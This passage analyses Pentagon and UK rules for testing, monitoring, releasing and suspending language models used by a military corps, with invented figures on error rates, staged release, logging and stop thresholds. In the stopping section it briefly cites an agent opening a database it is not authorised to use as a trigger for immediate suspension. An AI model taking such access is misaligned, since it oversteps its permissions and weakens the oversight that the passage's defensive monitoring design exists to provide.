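A single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If a vendor releases a new version every two months, it will have released nine more by the end of an 18-month review. Congress has written faster methods into law, including reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's review. But in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers that Kane and Chaudhry cite, nobody reported an authorisation in under six months, and reciprocity often meant repeating the whole review.

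The Department of War (2026) set a very different pace in its AI strategy of 9 January, often called the AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth told the chief digital and AI officer to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry describe the strategy as requiring the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, but the order requires only a schedule that makes this possible. A headquarters could keep an older version for one task without violating the order. This would still go against the strategy's general aim, since Hegseth added that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old".

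The strategy includes authorities to operate, testing and certification in its list of possible "blockers". It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but does not explicitly order them to measure how often a model gets a task wrong.

New models have often taken longer than 30 days to arrive. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost two months after the date OpenAI had expected, although ExecutiveGov had listed it as available by June. On classified networks, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. Both cases involved new vendors, so a new version from an established vendor may arrive faster. The Pentagon does not appear to have published release and deployment dates for each version, so outsiders can't tell how often it meets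 the 30-day target.

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that keeps using a worse model for a year also keeps making that model's mistakes, some of which can kill its own soldiers or civilians. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that the Pentagon's workforce is shrinking. If adoption is slow, the department could have too few people to work in the old way and no tools to work in a new one. Kane and Chaudhry partly agree with the case for speed, since they think many of the barriers to adoption were overdue for removal.

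They object that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to test what it adopts. It relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks, and they argue that rushed evaluation defeats its purpose because operators stop using systems they have learned to distrust. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In September three Democratic senators wrote that recent events had made them worry agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

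Which side is right depends largely on how likely a new version is to have a serious fault. Suppose five of the reports that reach the corps each day contain a warning. The current model leaves out 4% of warnings, and a sound new version would leave out 2%. Over 30 days the current model would miss six warnings and the new one three, so a month of testing means three extra missed warnings. Waiting a year for authorisation means about 36 extra missed warnings.

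Now suppose the new version has a hidden fault that makes it leave out 10% of warnings, and nobody notices for 30 days. It misses 15. If *q* is the chance of such a fault, the expected number of missed warnings in the first month is

release at once: 15*q* + 3(1 − *q*)

test first: 6

Testing first is better if *q* is above 25%, or above about 5% if the fault would cause 60 failures instead of 15. These invented numbers support the Pentagon's objection to year-long reviews, but also a month of testing wherever a fault could do great harm. The corps can estimate *q* for each task from its records of how many past updates failed the tests.

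### The Pentagon's testing offices

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that it slowed the fielding of good systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cut could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight.

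The office has since regained some posts. Figures in the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land-warfare section, which is closest to the corps's work, fell from 19 posts to four and then rose to five.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Each civilian post covered about three programmes before the cut and, if the list has stayed the same, covers almost four with the January staffing. This average understates the strain, because staff told GAO that they now oversee some programmes outside their expertise. They said this makes it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

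Restoring every post would not be enough for language models, because the department's manual for operational testing of AI excludes generative AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that another office, the Responsible AI Division, has taken on the work in practice. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. A council that lets Pentagon organisations share solutions to such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

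The division also answers to the chief digital and AI officer, who must speed up deployment under the January strategy. An official judged on speed has a reason to accept weak evidence. An independent test office is valuable partly because its director doesn't have that incentive.

### The review of ten projects

These staffing figures come from a GAO review published on 14 October 2026 and described by Military Times and KJZZ. The GAO surveyed ten of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building with AI. They included software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

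Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. A team that looks for risks should usually find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. It is more concerning that three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, because a system may not record what monitors need if nobody plans the monitoring during development. Four officials also said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 responsible-AI tenets.

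GAO's review shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are, because ten projects are too few to represent the other 290 or more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

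### Three bodies required by the 2026 defence act

Congress ordered the Pentagon to create three bodies that could fill some of these gaps. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out their duties and deadlines.

| Body | Main job | Due to exist by | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Prepare policy for advanced AI | 1 April 2026 | Report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
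| Sandbox task force | Promote isolated environments for training and experiments | 1 April 2026 | Briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 |
| Model assessment team | Write a common framework for assessing AI models | 1 June 2026 | Framework by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |

Kane and Chaudhry reported on 18 August that none of the three existed. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any of them since, but this is weak evidence that it has done nothing. The act does not require the department to tell the public when it sets up the steering committee, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties, because they are law.

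The assessments may also miss some important systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) limits "major" systems to those with at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven easily passes that threshold, but a target-ranking tool that only the corps's five analysts use does not, although its errors could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess powerful systems with few users.

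### Britain's rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a single directive for the whole life of an AI system. It covers language models used in personnel work, as well as AI for logistics planning and courses of action. It excludes common office tools if their output carries low risk. Most of the corps's eight tasks would therefore fall under it.

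Each use's risk rating determines who must approve it. Large organisations within the ministry, such as the Army, can approve uses with minor or moderate risk. Uses with major risk go to a defence-wide committee, and those with severe or critical risk go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI used in attacks merits special attention. By contrast, the director of the GAO review described the US responsible-AI tenets as a memo, not a department instruction.

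The British rating measures the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended, so it depends on how well people expect them to work. Suppose a ranking tool makes 20 dangerous errors a month. If its owner assumes that analysts catch 90% of them, two remain, but if tests show that analysts catch only 50%, ten remain. The rating should therefore use the catch rate that testers measured with real operators.

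The directive also requires tests of both new and existing abilities after an update, because training can make a model worse at something it used to do well. Staff must monitor the system's performance and its surroundings, and stop using it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. Each large organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. When a system moves to another organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

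These rules are more complete than what the Pentagon has published for language models, but they set no number of trials, maximum error rate or expiry date for test results. A British headquarters with the same eight tasks would have to set these itself. The ministry also described the directive as an "aiming point", because many of the tools for following it were still in development.

### Release, records and ownership

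The corps can release a new version in stages. At first it answers real requests alongside the old version, but only testers see its answers. Then one section uses it, and finally the whole staff does. If the corps issues 240 routine orders a month and the first section issues 24 of them, a fault can affect only a tenth of the orders while that section alone uses the new version and the staff looks for faults.

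A small first stage of release limits the damage but provides only weak evidence of safety. Twenty-four orders without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. Staged release therefore has to supplement the task tests rather than replace them.

The staff also needs a log of every use. It should record the model version and its standing instructions, the request, the sources and tools used, the output, the operator's changes and who approved the result. If the staff discovered on Friday that a version released on Monday confuses two unit names, and the model had drafted eight orders a day, officers could use the log to find the 40 orders they need to check again. Without a log, they might have to search every order since the update and guess which ones the model had drafted.

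Each task should have one named owner who can suspend the model without a superior's permission, because asking takes time and a pause is easier to reverse than a bad order. Restarting the model should require the approver's signature. When the owner moves to another post, the successor should read the test results and error log before accepting the job, much as the British directive requires when a system passes to a new owner.

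### When to stop

The owner should set the threshold for stopping the model before it enters service, because staff who depend on a system are tempted to explain away its errors. If tests suggest that 2% of supply forecasts fail, and the model makes 40 forecasts a day, the staff should expect between five and six failures a week on average. If the owner sets the threshold at 12 failures in a week, a model that still fails 2% of the time will reach it in only about 1% of weeks. If the failure rate rises to 6%, the model will reach it in about 90% of weeks.

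Some events should stop the model immediately, such as an order that sends troops to a bridge the staff knows has collapsed, or an agent opening a database it isn't authorised to use. A gap in the log should also stop it, since nobody can check what happened during the gap.

People find new faults more slowly when they check only part of the output. Analysts compare 12 of the 30 daily intelligence summaries with the original reports. If a new fault affects 5% of summaries and analysts notice it whenever they check an affected summary, they will find the first case after about two days on average. By then the model will probably have produced about three faulty summaries. Checking all 30 would usually reveal the fault on the first or second day, but the analysts don't have time for that.

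### When test evidence expires

The corps's test results should expire as soon as the model, its tools or its data change in a way that could affect the task. They should also expire after a fixed period, because the enemy, the terrain and the operators' habits can change while the software stays the same. The corps might set this period at six months for translation but 60 days for an agent that keeps a memory.

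A change to one part need not invalidate every test result. If the Army replaces a regulation, testers can update the file and rerun the questions that depend on it. If the staff give the planning agent another database, they must retest its planning, but the translations are unaffected. A new version of the shared model, however, affects every task that uses it.

Vendors might also change a model without telling the corps. To detect this, the staff can ask the model the same 100 questions every night. If three answers usually differ from the previous night's, but one night 20 do, something has probably changed, and the task owners should find out what before relying on their old test results. This method can miss changes that affect only requests unlike the 100 questions.

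### Working without the model

Stopping a model is safe only if the staff can do the work another way. British rules require training in varied situations, including when a human-machine team has to return to older ways of working. The corps should also calculate whether it has enough people to work that way.

If writing each routine order by hand takes three extra hours, eight orders a day would add 24 hours of work, or two hours for each of the 12 officers. They could probably keep this up for a few weeks.

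Intelligence summaries are harder to replace. Analysts have time to read only 120 of the 300 reports that arrive each day, so the head of the section must decide in advance which to read first, or borrow people from elsewhere. A second model can help if it has passed the same tests. Returning to the old version is often the quickest option, provided the vendor still offers it and it has no known security flaw.

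### An update for the corps's eight tasks

Suppose the vendor releases a new version and will switch off the old one after ten working days. The official responsible for the network has already authorised the new version, and the corps has six people to grade tests. Grading the tests for seven tasks would take them about 20 working days, at ten minutes per output and the trial counts the corps set earlier. The eighth task, target ranking, uses a separate purpose-built program.

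The graders start with four tasks that need fewer trials. They test summaries next because that is where the staff's alternative is weakest. Routine orders and courses of action can wait because people can prepare both by hand.

| Task | Tests end on working day | What happens after day 10 | Who signs for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5 | Continues | Head of the intelligence section |
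| Questions about regulations | 5 | Continues | Head of each section that uses it |
| Small programs | 5 | Continues | Head of each section that uses them |
| Supply forecasts | 5 | Continues | Chief logistics officer |
| Intelligence summaries | 10 | Continues | Head of the intelligence section |
| Routine orders | 15 | Suspended for five working days | Chief operations officer |
| Courses of action | 20 | Suspended for ten working days | Corps commander |
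| Target ranking, in exercises only | No retest of the ranking program | Continues without the general model's warnings | Corps commander, before the warnings return |

Until day 10, all the tasks can continue on the old version. The table assumes that the new version passes every test. Suppose instead that its summaries fail when two reports contradict each other. The head of the intelligence section could approve it for other reports only if analysts can pick out the contradictory ones before the model reads them. If they can't, summaries stop on day 10 and analysts start reading the 120 most important reports each day.

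Twenty working days are about four weeks, so these tests would only just fit within the Pentagon's 30 days, and only if the network approval were immediate. But with six versions a year, the graders would spend almost half their working time on updates. The corps could reduce that time by skipping some versions, provided the vendor keeps the older ones running.

If a general model ranked targets, six graders would need another 52 working days to test each version to the stricter standard for that task. The next version would arrive after about 42 working days, so the corps would never finish testing one before the next replaced it. The purpose-built program avoids this problem because its owners can leave it unchanged until they have a reason to improve it.
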